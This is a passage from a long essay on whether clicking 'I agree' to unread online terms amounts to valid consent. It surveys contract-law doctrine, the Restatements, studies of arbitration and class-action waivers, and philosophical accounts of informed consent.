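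They also consider a buyer who is unhappy with her deal and complains that other shoppers' choices protected her less well than her own informed choice would have. They find this somewhat more persuasive than the other fairness arguments for compulsory disclosure, but reply that her complaint would be much weaker if the state had made the information easy to get. However, easier access barely changed how many shoppers opened licences, so most buyers would gain only an opportunity that they won't use.

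Her complaint is about consent, so showing that users are protected doesn't answer it. If careful patients drive bad surgeons out of business, operations become safer even for patients who never ask questions, but safer surgery doesn't mean that a patient has agreed to an operation. Similarly, a court that enforces unread terms because competition has kept them reasonable is relying on the quality of the terms, since the click shows only that the user wanted the service.

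## Agreeing to the whole form without knowing its clauses

Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who led the drafting of America's Uniform Commercial Code, argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that someone who signs an unread form specifically agrees to the few terms she discussed with the seller, such as the price, and to the general type of deal. She does not agree to any particular clause in the fine print. But in a passage that *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* quotes, he wrote that she does give "a blanket assent (not a specific assent) to any not unreasonable or indecent terms" on the seller's form, provided that they don't undercut what she discussed.

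The American Law Institute, the body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes the Restatements, has explained blanket assent as delegation. According to its principles for software contracts, buyers leave the drafting of reasonable terms to the seller, just as they leave the design of the program to its engineers. The comparison makes not reading look sensible, but it also limits what the buyer accepts, since a buyer who trusts the engineers has not agreed to a program that wipes her hard disk. Ayres and Schwartz point out that Llewellyn's theory doesn't require an opportunity to read, because someone can delegate the drafting of terms she cannot see. She needs to know only that there are terms, which is roughly the Ninth Circuit's test in *Berman*.

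### Section 211 and the reasonable-expectations test

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts turned this idea into a rule in 1981. Under section 211(3), which lawyers call the reasonable-expectations test, a term is not part of the agreement if the drafter has reason to believe that the signer would have refused the contract had she known the term was in it. The official comments acknowledge that customers don't ordinarily read or understand standard terms, and compare the form to a cheque on which a debtor has left the amount blank, where the creditor may fill in a figure but not an infinite one.

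A court can seldom find out directly what a drafter had reason to believe about its customers, so the comments let it infer this from a clause that is bizarre or oppressive, removes the substance of terms the parties expressly agreed to, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. The inference is stronger if the signer had no chance to read the clause or could not have found it.

The Iowa Supreme Court used a draft of this section in *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual* (1975). Thieves had taken chemicals from a fertiliser company's warehouse, leaving tyre tracks in the mud and marks on an inside door. The company had burglary insurance, but the policy defined burglary as requiring visible marks on the outside of the building, and there were none. The court refused to apply this definition. It accepted that a buyer might expect to have to show that a burglary was not an inside job, but the tracks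 and the damaged door had shown that.

Ayres and Schwartz report that few courts have relied on the section except in insurance disputes. The Arizona Supreme Court did so in *Broemmer v. Abortion Services of Phoenix* (1992). A patient had signed an arbitration agreement among other forms, in under five minutes and without explanation, and the court held that the agreement fell outside her reasonable expectations. Ayres and Schwartz think such rulings are rare because a judge without surveys has no good evidence of what customers expect, so the section in practice invites him to find a clause surprising when he dislikes it. American judges, they write, commonly decline invitations to review fairness.

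Hillman and Rachlinski's *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* concludes that blanket assent, together with the reasonable-expectations test and the rules against unconscionable terms, should govern online forms as it does paper ones. But if courts seldom use the reasonable-expectations test, blanket assent binds users without most of the protection that Llewellyn attached to it.

### Consent to be bound

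Randy Barnett, a law professor at Georgetown, defends form contracts by changing what consent is supposed to cover. In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), he traces much of the hostility towards them to the assumption that a contract is a kind of promise. If a promise binds because the person making it chose to do a particular thing, a signer who doesn't know what the form requires has hardly promised anything.

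*Contract Is Not Promise; Contract Is Consent* (Barnett, 2011) argues that even ordinary contracts don't bind as promises, because the promise view cannot explain the objective theory of assent, as Zehmer's joke sale illustrates. Charles Fried, whose *Contract as Promise* (1981) is the best-known defence of the promise view, admits that when a court holds someone to the ordinary meaning of his words against his real intention, it is applying a standard from outside the promise. Barnett argues instead that a contract binds because a person has shown an intention to be legally bound. He treats keeping promises as a matter of private ethics and enforcing consent to be bound as a matter of justice.

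A person can show an intention to be bound by terms without knowing what they say. Barnett imagines asking his dearest friend to write down whatever he wants done and put it in a sealed envelope, and promising to do it. The promise makes sense even though Barnett doesn't know what is inside, and in his view a person can consent to unread terms in the same way. He accepts that this consent does not extend to radically unexpected terms, and that courts may scrutinise some form terms in a way that would be wrong for a negotiated contract.

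He endorses *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), which shows more clearly how far he would let forms go. A passenger from Washington State was injured on a cruise, and a clause on her ticket required her to sue in Florida. The US Supreme Court enforced the clause, reasoning that such clauses save cruise lines money and so lower fares. But the Court kept the power to check them for fundamental fairness.

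The envelope example shows that people can consent to unknown content, but it is weaker evidence that clicking "Sign up" is consent of that kind. Barnett explicitly says he will do whatever the envelope contains, and he is speaking to someone who cares about him and would be embarrassed to ask for too much. Few people would make the same offer to a stranger with something to sell. His exclusion of radically unexpected terms also brings back the problem courts had under section 211, since a judge still has to decide what counts as unexpected.

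### Market price and ordinary ignorance

In *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, Kenneth Ching (2014) argues that Barnett's theory leaves it unclear whether there is any limit to what people can consent to through a form. Ching also rejects the approach in *Carnival* and proposes that signing a form means consenting to pay the market price. This has the advantage of tying consent to something buyers do notice. But if buyers don't compare licences, a program sold with a harsh licence may be a bad bargain at the market price, and many online services charge no money. It is also hard to see what the market price implies about a clause on where to sue.

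Wayne Barnes, of Texas A&M University, argues in *Defending Form Contract Consent* (2025) that signing a form without reading it is a reasonable choice, so holding the signer to it respects her autonomy. He finds a similar conclusion in the law of informed consent to medical treatment, where more may be at stake, and recalls that courts once enforced sealed documents against people who could not read. He also cites evidence that consumers believe a signature or click commits them to all the terms.

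The medical comparison seems to favour his critics, because a doctor has to offer the explanation before the patient can sensibly decline it, and is there to answer questions. The survey evidence is compatible with the finding, described earlier, that people regard consent to boilerplate as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, since someone can believe she is legally bound and still think she agreed to very little.

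In 2026 Barnes added an argument from consistency. *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness* lists rules throughout contract law that bind people who lack full knowledge. A party who goes ahead knowing that she is missing information usually can't escape by pleading mistake. A contract can incorporate another document that one side hasn't read. Two businesses that exchange conflicting forms may have a contract before either knows whose terms govern it.

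These examples refute the claim that contracts always require knowledge of every term. They give weaker support to unread consumer forms, because the businesses in the last example write forms too and can protect themselves. Some of Barnes's other examples, such as terms that arrive after the purchase, are practices that critics of boilerplate already reject. He does not defend the clauses themselves. He thinks that attacks on consent will keep failing in court and that legislatures should regulate the bad terms directly.

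### Warning only of bad surprises

Ayres and Schwartz want to make assent real for the terms where it matters. People learn about contracts from reading, friends, reviews and past purchases, so they often know roughly what a form says. But they may think its terms are better or worse than they are. A seller has a reason to correct customers who underestimate its terms, because their mistake loses it sales, but no reason to correct those who overestimate them.

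In a 1989 survey of 1,484 American adults, some people underestimated what a standard homeowner's policy covered and others overestimated it. Slightly more than half wrongly thought that it did not cover riot damage, which did them little harm if they bought the policy anyway. Of those who offered an opinion on floods, a majority wrongly believed they were covered.

Under the proposal, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would require large sellers to survey their customers. If at least half of them expected a term, or expected something worse, the term would be enforceable even if the seller buried it in the fine print. If a majority expected something better, the seller would need the warning box described earlier and a separate click. It would also have to test whether most people who read the box understood it. Rival firms and consumer groups could run their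 own surveys, which would discourage sellers from asking questions designed to hide the problem.

In a test of this on Facebook's terms in the winter of 2012–13, 242 people in New Haven answered 25 questions for $5 each. Among those who had to give a best guess, 21 terms needed no warning. One question described a user who "likes" a pizza chain, after which her grandmother sees an advertisement with the user's name and photograph, and 54% knew that Facebook's terms allowed this. Four terms did need a warning, though the paper's closing pages give the number as five. One let Facebook share a user's friend list with apps even if she had set the list to "Only Me". Another was that the phone company's normal charges still applied, so a majority can be wrong about something fairly trivial.

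The sample was small and came largely from Yale, and the study is offered only as a demonstration. The paper also cites an experiment by Joshua Mitts on phone and credit-card contracts, in which a warning box improved understanding by a modest nine to ten percent. People were less likely to choose a provider whose box contained six warnings. The scheme is attractive because it replaces a judge's guess about what people expect with a survey.

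### The Restatement of Consumer Contracts

The American Law Institute began work on a separate Restatement for consumer contracts in 2012 and published it twelve years later. Its drafters, called Reporters, included Marotta-Wurgler and Ben-Shahar, the critic of disclosure laws. McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, describes the conflict they faced. Their job was to restate the law, but courts were enforcing unread terms based on notices that the Reporters thought were useless.

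Their solution was "salience". A term is salient if it affects the decisions of a substantial number of consumers, as the price usually does. In the early drafts, courts could never strike down a salient term as unconscionable, meaning unfair in both its making and its content, because competition would keep it in check. For every other term, a court would assume the making was unfair, however clear the notice, and review only the content. This would in effect have turned the informed-minority argument into a legal rule, with judges stepping in wherever the argument failed.

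Consumer groups and state attorneys general objected that no court had used such a concept. They also feared that proving whether a term was salient would take the kind of market evidence used in antitrust cases, which few consumers could afford. Melvin Eisenberg, a contracts scholar, complained that the draft made any term part of the contract after reasonable notice and a chance to read, and had dropped the protection of section 211(3). Some business lawyers also opposed the project, but because they expected it to produce more lawsuits. At the Institute's meeting in May 2019, the members argued until time ran out and approved only the section on definitions.

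The members approved a revised version in 2022, and the final text appeared in 2024. Salience is no longer in the rules, though it survives in the commentary. American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* is now a compromise between the two camps:

- Under section 2, a standard term becomes part of the contract if the business shows that the consumer agreed to the transaction after reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable opportunity to review it.
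- Under section 4, courts interpret standard terms so as to fulfil the consumer's reasonable expectations. A comment allows them to refuse effect even to a clear term that conflicts with those expectations.
- Under section 6, a term is unfair in its making if a reasonable consumer is unaware of it or doesn't understand its implications, and so doesn't take it into account.

If almost nobody opens the terms, nearly every clause meets the section 6 condition, and the court's decision depends on the clauses' content. The result is close to Llewellyn's, in which the customer accepts the whole form except its indecent parts.

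The people who worked on the text disagree about how much it protects consumers. Steve Weise, who sits on the Institute's Council and acted as go-between in the later negotiations, reads the sections together in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the "Totality of the Circumstances"* (2025) and finds significant protection, since section 2 is only the first test. McCoy, who advised on the project, concludes that consumer contracts remain easy to enter and hard to escape. She argues that most consumers can't afford to sue and that arbitration clauses keep many others out of court, so a defence that only a judge can apply won't help them. Her objection would be hard to answer by rewording the sections, and it applies equally to section 211.

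### When harsh terms become normal

Under any test based on expectations, a harsh clause can become enforceable just by becoming common, because people learn what to expect from what companies usually do. The patient in *Broemmer* could say that she had not expected an arbitration agreement, but her case would have been weaker if every clinic in Arizona had used the same form. A clause can also become common quickly. Patterson notes in *Standardization of Standard-Form Contracts* that trade associations often agree on one standard contract for many firms, which makes the firms' offers easier to compare but ends competition on the terms they share.

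The warning box has the same problem. Ayres and Schwartz accept that a warning may teach customers to expect a clause, after which the seller can move it from the box to the fine print. They regard this as a success, and it is if only knowledge matters. But knowing about a clause doesn't give customers a choice when every company uses it.

In practice, the wording of section 211(3) makes things worse, although it seems to offer a way out. The court has to ask whether the signer would have refused the contract, rather than whether the term surprised her. Someone who needs a phone and knows that every network has the same clause will sign. The attorney credited with adding this wording told the Institute in 1970 that people often sign contracts containing provisions they dislike and "take the good with the bad". Ayres and Schwartz reply that a person who hasn't read the terms is not knowingly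 taking the bad. Their reply is fair while the clause is obscure, but it fails once everybody has heard of the clause.

A better answer distinguishes two meanings of "expect". A teacher may expect her pupils to hand in their homework on Monday and also expect that several of them won't. The first is a standard and the second a prediction, and only the prediction changes when more pupils stop doing their homework. Similarly, suppose the creditors in a town regularly filled in blank cheques for a tenth more than they were owed. A debtor who knew this would predict the overcharge when she handed over her cheque, but she would not have authorised it. If blanket assent authorises the drafter to fill in reasonable terms, a clause that exceeds this authority still exceeds it when every other drafter does the same.

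Often the deal itself limits which clauses can bind the customer. A clause that excludes burglary from burglary insurance fails however many insurers use it, because it contradicts what the customer was buying. The comment to section 4 of the new Restatement ties consumers' expectations to what the business told them, the typical purpose of such transactions and the value of the core terms. A company can't easily change any of these by adding boilerplate.

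An arbitration clause is harder, since it leaves the product as advertised. To decide whether the user's blanket assent covers such a clause, a judge needs a standard from outside the deal. The natural starting point is the law that would apply without the clause. The judge can then ask how far the clause departs from that law and whether the business has a good reason. Ayres and Schwartz object that no accepted theory of fairness exists for terms that people choose freely, and that reviewing clauses after a dispute leaves both sides unsure which will stand. Their first point assumes an informed choice, which is missing here. The uncertainty is a real problem, but lawmakers can reduce it by settling the standard in advance. Barnes's statutes would do this clause by clause, and European law combines a general test of unfairness with a list of suspect terms. Israel has a tribunal that can examine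 a standard form before any dispute arises, often at the seller's request.

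## Clauses that remove legal rights

When a contract doesn't cover a point, the law supplies a rule. If a shop sells a heater and nobody mentions its quality, American sales law adds a promise, called an implied warranty, that the heater is fit for ordinary use. If the heater catches fire, the buyer can sue, usually before a jury, and recover her foreseeable losses. Lawyers call such rules defaults. Kim (2025), in *Consent and Dispute Resolution Clauses*, describes them as the product of collective deliberation by courts, policymakers and lawmakers, and notes that the parties to a contract can generally change them. Other rules are mandatory. For instance, a company can't use a contract to escape liability for deliberately injuring a customer.

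A form replaces the default rules by setting out the company's own, which then apply to the customer instead.

### Four clauses and what they leave

A choice-of-court clause names the place where the customer must sue. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carnival Cruise Lines, Inc. v. Shute* (1991), which Barnett endorses. Eulala Shute slipped on a deck mat during a cruise that began and ended in Los Angeles. The clause let her and her husband keep their claim but required them to bring it in Florida, when they could otherwise have tried to sue at home in Washington State. The majority noted that the Shutes had conceded they had notice of the clause, and so presumed they could have rejected the contract "with impunity". Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that passengers like them got their tickets only after paying and that another clause ruled out refunds. He attached a copy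 of the ticket in its original type size, with the Florida clause as the eighth of 25 numbered paragraphs.

Paragraph 4 of the same ticket stated that Carnival was not liable for death or injury, even if its own negligence was the cause. Without such a clause, someone hurt by a company's carelessness can recover what the injury cost her, but with one she can often recover no more than a refund. *Abuse of Contract* (2025), by the law professor Andrea Boyack, found that companies that cap damages usually limit them to what the customer paid over some period, or to a small sum such as $50.

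Carnival printed Paragraph 4 even though a 1936 federal statute made such exclusions void on passenger ships using American ports, so the clause could not have defeated Mrs Shute's claim. A void clause can still be useful to a company if customers believe it and give up their claims, and Boyack cites a 1997 study by Dennis Stolle and Andrew Slain as evidence that some do.

A customer who agrees to an arbitration clause can still bring a claim, but an arbitrator decides it instead of a judge, and she gives up the ordinary right to appeal. The arbitrator does not have to follow precedent, and courts can overturn the decision only on very narrow grounds. Some companies let customers opt out, typically by mailing a letter within about a month.

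These clauses can apply well beyond the purchase. One AT&T form covered claims "arising out of or relating to any aspect of the relationship". In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against a couple gravely injured in a crash involving an Uber driver. *The Hidden Traps of 'I Agree'*, in International Policy Digest, reports that they could not sue Uber because their daughter had clicked "I agree" in Uber Eats, the company's food-delivery app, for an order that had nothing to do with the crash. They could still take their claim to an arbitrator. Another article called *Abuse of Contract* (Cherry, 2026) describes terms that claim to govern separate later transactions or to cover the account holder's family, and proposes a new cause of action for customers.

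A class-action waiver stops a customer from suing on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that it had advertised as free. A class action could have covered every customer who had paid the tax, and the lawyers could have taken their fee from the total. AT&T's terms allowed the couple only an individual arbitration over their $30.22. California's courts treated such waivers as unconscionable when customers accused a company of cheating large numbers of people out of small sums. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 law requiring courts to enforce arbitration agreements, overrode California's rule.

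Boyack notes that some courts are reluctant to enforce a class-action waiver that isn't paired with an arbitration clause. This gives companies a good reason to use both.

### Private legislation

A phone company's standard form changes the rules for millions of people. In a 1943 article on adhesion contracts, Kessler warned that freedom of contract allowed powerful firms to legislate for their customers without appearing to do so. W. David Slawson developed the idea in "Standard Form Contracts and Democratic Control of Lawmaking Power" (1971). He argued that in a democracy a rule should get its authority from either the agreement of the people it binds or a lawmaker who answers to them, and that an unread form has neither. He wanted courts to review forms much as they review the rules of government agencies.

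The law professor Margaret Jane Radin makes the argument most fully in *Boilerplate* (2013). She imagines two worlds. In World A, two parties bargain and each consents to the exchange. In World B, the world of boilerplate, people enter contracts without knowing it, or at least without being able to do anything about it. She thinks courts and scholars have stretched World A's idea of agreement to cover World B.

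Radin argues that courts damage the idea of consent when they treat doubtful consent as real. Boyack's *The Shape of Consumer Contracts* (2023) quotes her as writing that "the normative idea of consent inherent to contract is being degraded." If it is enough that a customer could have found the terms, consent means no more than notice.

Her complaint about democracy is that legislatures and courts publicly established the right to sue as a group, but a company can remove it for all its customers by editing a web page. Once its competitors copy the clause, hardly anyone still has the right, although no legislature has voted to repeal it.

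The complaint about democracy depends partly on the complaint about consent. If a million customers understood an arbitration clause and chose it, they would have decided for themselves to give up their right to sue in court. But class actions also protect people who never agreed to such a clause, because they make it expensive for companies to cheat the public.

*Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts* (Feldman, 2014) is a full-length reply to Radin. Feldman, an attorney for the US Army, accuses Radin of reviving a theory of assent based on what people privately think, which courts long ago gave up for the objective theory. He also relies on the duty to read. He argues that because about 99 percent of contracts consist largely of standard forms, treating them as merely "purported" contracts would damage the whole system of consumer trade.

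Standard forms are so widely used that any reform invalidating them wholesale would face a serious problem. But Feldman spends much of the reply explaining what the law of assent is, while Radin objects that the law is wrong. Her main remedy lies outside contract law, in a new tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) of intentionally depriving people of basic legal rights.

### What a hundred companies' terms contain

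Boyack's study measured how common these clauses are in the online terms of 100 companies in six industries, from Walmart and Google to a credit union in Wichita. One researcher checked the terms for eleven kinds of clause in the second half of 2021, and another had done the same by June 2022. Where their readings differed, Boyack and both researchers examined the text together.

| Clause | Companies out of 100 |
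|---|---|
| Company may change the terms alone | 100 |
| Limit on the types of damages | 98 |
| No implied warranties | 96 |
| Choice of court | 79 |
| No jury trial | 68 |
| Arbitration required | 66 |
| No class actions | 65 |
| Less time to sue | 31 |

Boyack concludes that customers can't express a preference for better terms by shopping around, since companies offer essentially the same ones. Her figures support this for warranties and damages, but less so for disputes. A third of the companies did not require arbitration. Walmart's terms required it and barred class actions, while Amazon's did neither.

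Uniform terms are also ambiguous evidence, because companies would converge on a clause whether it exploited inattentive buyers or cut costs and allowed lower prices. The study's sample was not random, and its data show only that a clause was present, not that a court would enforce it.

Regulation seems to have reduced the use of arbitration clauses. Only 42% of the financial companies required arbitration, compared with 82% of the retailers. Boyack also cites research on credit-card companies, where the share with arbitration clauses fell from 95% to 48% between 2009 and 2010 after regulators expressed concern.

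Her 2023 article proposes that the law stop treating the choice to buy something as agreement to lose rights. A click would still bind the customer to "constructive" terms, which the transaction needs to work, such as price, delivery and returns. "Destructive" terms, which only reduce the customer's default rights, would have no legal effect. A Walmart customer would have to follow the returns policy but could still take Walmart to court.

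The distinction is easiest to apply to clauses about disputes, because a sale works just as well without them. It is harder to apply to caps on liability. A free file-storage service that had to pay for every lost file might start charging or close down, so its cap is arguably part of what makes the service possible. Some customers might also gladly give up class actions for a discount. Boyack suggests that companies could offer this as a separate choice with its own price.

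### Unconscionability

Courts can already refuse to enforce unfair terms. The classic case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). A shop in Washington, D.C., sold goods on instalments under a contract that let it repossess every item until the customer had paid for all of them. Ora Williams fell behind after buying a stereo, and the shop tried to take back things she had bought since 1957. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a buyer with little bargaining power who signs an unreasonable contract, barely knowing its terms, has probably not agreed to all of them. A court should then ask whether the terms are too unfair to enforce.

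Judges usually find a term unconscionable only if both the way the contract was made and the term itself are unfair, but many accept less unfairness in one where there is more in the other. A judge who finds a term unconscionable can refuse to enforce the contract at all, remove the term or limit its effect.

Most online contracts are somewhat unfair in how they are made, since customers can't negotiate. Customers who challenge a clause usually have more trouble showing that its content is unfair. Courts often ask whether a term shocks the conscience, which is difficult to show for a clause that two thirds of companies use. The family in *Garcia v. Roblox* lost partly because they had not identified any clause with unfair content.

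Federal law further restricts the unconscionability doctrine. After *Concepcion*, a state court can still reject an arbitration clause with an unusually harsh feature, such as ruinous fees, but it can't use the doctrine to require class procedures. The doctrine also helps only customers who bring a case, and few will do so over $30. If the judge only removes the clause, the company is left with the rule that would have applied anyway, so it risks little by including the clause.

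Feldman considers the unconscionability defence far more robust than Radin allows. Boyack cites a 2014 study of North Carolina cases in which unconscionability claims succeeded only 3.37% of the time. That figure comes from one state, and lawyers may add weak unconscionability claims to cases that are mainly about something else. It also leaves out people who saw the clause and never sued.

### Defaults, prices and small claims

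One defence of these clauses is that default rules are meant to be changed by contract. A legislature that wants a right to survive any contract can say so, as Congress did for injured ship passengers in 1936. In 2017 the federal consumer finance regulator limited the use of arbitration clauses to block class actions, and Congress overturned the rule within months. In 2022 Congress barred companies from forcing claims of sexual assault and harassment into arbitration. This history weakens Radin's complaint that companies are overriding democratic decisions, at least where lawmakers have considered a clause and left it alone.

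However, the law lets parties change default rules out of respect for their choices, and here only the company has chosen. Kim thinks consumers don't really consent to clauses about disputes. She calls these clauses "latent" because they do nothing until something goes wrong, and people who expect a purchase to go well have little reason to think about them. In her view, buying a $20 toaster requires only a weak form of consent, but giving up the right to sue requires a stronger one. Clauses about disputes also affect mandatory rights, because a ban on cheating customers does little for a customer who can't afford to enforce it.

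Another defence is that companies pass their savings on to customers. In *Carnival*, the majority wrote that "it stands to reason" that passengers benefit through lower fares, but cited no figures. Justice Stevens replied that the same reasoning would justify a complete waiver of liability. Boyack found no evidence that savings reach customers, and no apparent link between companies' prices and the harshness of their terms. Aldi, a discount grocer, had the mildest terms of the 17 retailers. Her study did not compare the prices of similar products, which she accepts would be a proper test. If a fairer clause would cost five cents on a $50 program, as Bakos and colleagues estimated, any saving on disputes is probably small. Radin adds that a forced sale of rights is not voluntary even at a fair price.

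Arbitration may also serve small claims better than a court. AT&T's unusually generous clause required it to pay the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous, and at least $7,500 if the arbitrator awarded a customer more than the company's last offer. The trial judge thought the Concepcions were better off under it than in a class action, which might have brought them a few dollars after years. That may well be true for a customer who complains. But suppose a company overcharges 100,000 customers by $30 each and 100 of them complain. It can repay all 100 in full and keep $2,997,000. A class action might pay each customer less than $30, but it could make the company give up most of the money.

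Companies' contracts are some of the best evidence of why they use arbitration. Boyack cites a 2008 study by Theodore Eisenberg, Geoffrey Miller and Emily Sherwin, who found arbitration clauses in about three quarters of the consumer contracts they examined, but in only a tenth of the same companies' contracts with other businesses. They suggested that the companies were trying to prevent group claims. Disputes between businesses tend to be larger and may suit the courts better, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it does weaken the claim that companies choose arbitration because it settles disputes better.

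## Whether consent without reading is valid

Companies usually defend their clauses by saying that the customer agreed to them. The courts' tests determine whether she made a contract, but whether her click made it right to hold her to each clause is a moral question. Philosophers have studied that question mostly in medicine and medical research, because a surgeon who is mistaken about consent operates on someone without permission.

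Suppose a woman signs up for a photo storage app. The page shows the price, $5 a month, above the "Sign up" button. A notice beside the button says that pressing it means agreeing to the linked terms of service, which she doesn't open. The terms contain an arbitration clause and, as in the NameDrop experiment, a clause that gives the company her first child. Almost everyone would agree that she owes the $5 and keeps the child, but people disagree about the arbitration clause.

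The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent lists the usual conditions of valid consent, which are that a person is competent to decide, decides freely and has adequate information.

Competence is the least problematic condition for valid consent. Most adults can understand a $5 subscription and decide whether they want it. The biases that affect how people weigh risks online also affect their choices about mortgages and operations, so treating those biases as incompetence, as some critics do, would invalidate far too many agreements. Children are an exception. The daughter in the Roblox case could have disowned her contract because she was a minor, and a company often can't tell who is clicking the button.

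### What the company must tell and what the user must understand

The condition about information covers both what the company may have to tell the user and what the user may have to understand. Millum and Bromwich, philosophers who work on medical research, argue in *Informed Consent* (2021) that these are not the same. They reject what they call the standard view, that consent is valid only if the person understands everything the other side must disclose.

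On the standard view, one gap in understanding invalidates the whole consent, so the subscriber might not even owe the $5 unless her click counts as several separate consents. Much medical research would also lack valid consent. In a 2001 study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% wrongly believed that the treatment being tested had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Researchers knew of such findings and continued much as before.

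Millum and Bromwich test the view with a pair of cases, simplified here. A researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has two known risks and may have others that nobody has discovered. The drug does have a third risk. If the researcher doesn't know about it, the volunteer's consent seems valid. If she knows and doesn't tell him, it seems invalid. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases. His consent is invalid in the second case because she controlled his decision by choosing what he would hear.

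On this account, first set out in Bromwich and Millum (2013), disclosure protects people from that kind of control. Someone who asks for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it matters to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also explain it in a way the other person can understand. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish has not disclosed them.

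The person who consents needs to understand much less. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), the same two philosophers argue that competence and free choice are not enough without some understanding, which they break into three parts:

1. that someone is asking for her consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
3. what she would be permitting.

A person can validly consent without knowing the risks or the other person's purpose. I can lend a friend my car without knowing where he is going. But a patient who mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic, and says yes, has not consented to having her blood drawn.

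Other philosophers have moved away from the standard view. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a waiver that depends more on successful communication than on how much information is given. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a University of Oxford talk, Gopal Sreenivasan argues that valid consent does not require understanding the standard disclosure.

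If they are right, the subscriber's not having read the terms doesn't settle whether her consent is valid. She knew that pressing the button meant agreeing to something, and she knew how to refuse. The remaining questions are what she knew she was permitting and whether the company controlled her choice.

### Which acts the click covers

A patient who lets a nurse "draw some blood" has permitted a thin needle in the arm and a small sample, but not the loss of two pints or a needle in the foot, although the words could stretch that far. Millum and Bromwich explain this by the way people communicate, with both sides relying on the setting and shared habits to fill in what the words leave out.

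They add that a request can describe an act too vaguely for anyone to consent to it, as in "I would like to do something to your body." "I agree to the terms of service" is nearly as vague, but it has some content because people know roughly what such documents are for. The subscriber can expect the company to store her photographs, charge her card every month and close her account if she uses it for fraud. She has agreed to these things without reading about them, which is close to Llewellyn's blanket assent.

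Suppose a customer accepts a photo app's terms without reading them, and one clause gives the company her child. She hasn't consented to that clause, since nobody who asks a customer to accept a photo app's terms is understood to be asking for a child. But this example is a poor test of whether reading matters, because she couldn't give her child away even if she had read the clause and agreed to it. A clause claiming her car is a better test. She could give the company her car if she wanted to, so if clicking without reading doesn't transfer it, the reason is that she didn't know about the clause.

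The arbitration clause is harder to judge. Millum and Bromwich require a person to understand how her consent changes what each side may do, and a subscriber who thinks she can still sue in court doesn't understand this. They wrote about clinical trials and don't discuss arbitration, but their account seems to count against the clause unless she had some idea of it. She probably knew that the terms said something about disputes, and a defender of the clause can argue that this is enough, just as the patient needn't know which laboratory will test her blood. But the laboratory is a detail of what happens after the patient gives permission, whereas the subscriber loses her right to go to court by agreeing.

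The clause may also fail the disclosure requirement. Millum and Bromwich warn that researchers risk invalidating consent when they keep using methods they know don't convey information, even though better ones are available. By this standard, a clause behind a link is barely disclosed, since companies can easily discover that hardly anyone opens their terms. Millum and Bromwich even complain that medical consent forms look like terms and conditions, so people treat them like an "Agree" button.

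This objection is limited because withholding a fact controls a decision only if knowing the fact might have changed it. If the subscriber would have signed up anyway, because she wanted the app and every rival had the same clause, the company did not get her agreement by hiding the clause. Section 211(3) of the Restatement has the same weakness, since it depends on whether the signer would have refused had she known about the term.

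### A right not to know

Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), in *Online consent*, accept that users are uninformed but deny that this invalidates their consent. They borrow the idea of a patient's right not to know from medical ethics and apply it mainly to privacy policies.

1. A competent patient may refuse an operation that would do her good. Refusing information is usually less dangerous than refusing treatment, so she may refuse information too.
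2. The same reasons apply online. People are entitled to decide what to fill their minds with, and they have better uses for their time. McDonald and Cranor put the total cost of reading privacy policies at more than $780 billion.
3. Someone who exercises this right releases the other side from its duty to inform her, and her consent can still be valid. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two medical ethicists, imagine a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. He asks his doctors to do everything possible and not to tell him whether that includes a transfusion. If they give him one, he can't accuse them of assault.
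4. A user who could open the terms with one click, and accepts without doing so, signals that she would rather not know. The paper's example is a visitor to the European Parliament's website, named Ignoramus, who accepts its cookies (small files that let a site recognise a visitor) without opening the policy.
5. Her consent is therefore valid unless something else defeats it.

The right has exceptions, such as serious harm to other people. Chomanski and Lauwaert also set aside whether users are competent and free, so they don't claim to have fully vindicated online consent.

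Two other ethicists, John Harris and Kirsty Keywood, object that a person without crucial information can't govern her own life, so she can't appeal to autonomy to defend her ignorance. Chomanski and Lauwaert reply that internet users do have the crucial information. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought companies were tracking all or most of what they did online or on their phones. In another study that year, 89% of respondents knew Google collected personal data about them, although they knew less about what it did with the data.

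The fourth step is the weakest. A user may click the button because she has decided that the terms aren't worth her time, because she didn't notice the link, or out of habit, and the company can't tell which. The Jehovah's Witness declines to hear the information because he knows what he might find out. Chomanski and Lauwaert add a version in which the doctors leave him a closed envelope describing the procedures, but there too he knows what is inside. Plaut and Bartlett's students, by contrast, often thought that the agreements didn't matter. Someone who believes that the terms contain nothing of interest isn't deliberately avoiding information.

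A user who skips the terms for lack of time has still decided that they aren't worth an hour, and that decision is often reasonable. Chomanski and Lauwaert compare it with joining an amateur rugby team without studying the injury statistics. But the company that wants the user's agreement also decides how long the terms will be, whereas the team didn't make the statistics tedious to read. If a surgeon handed a patient 12,000 words of legal prose, few people would take the patient's failure to read them as a wish not to know.

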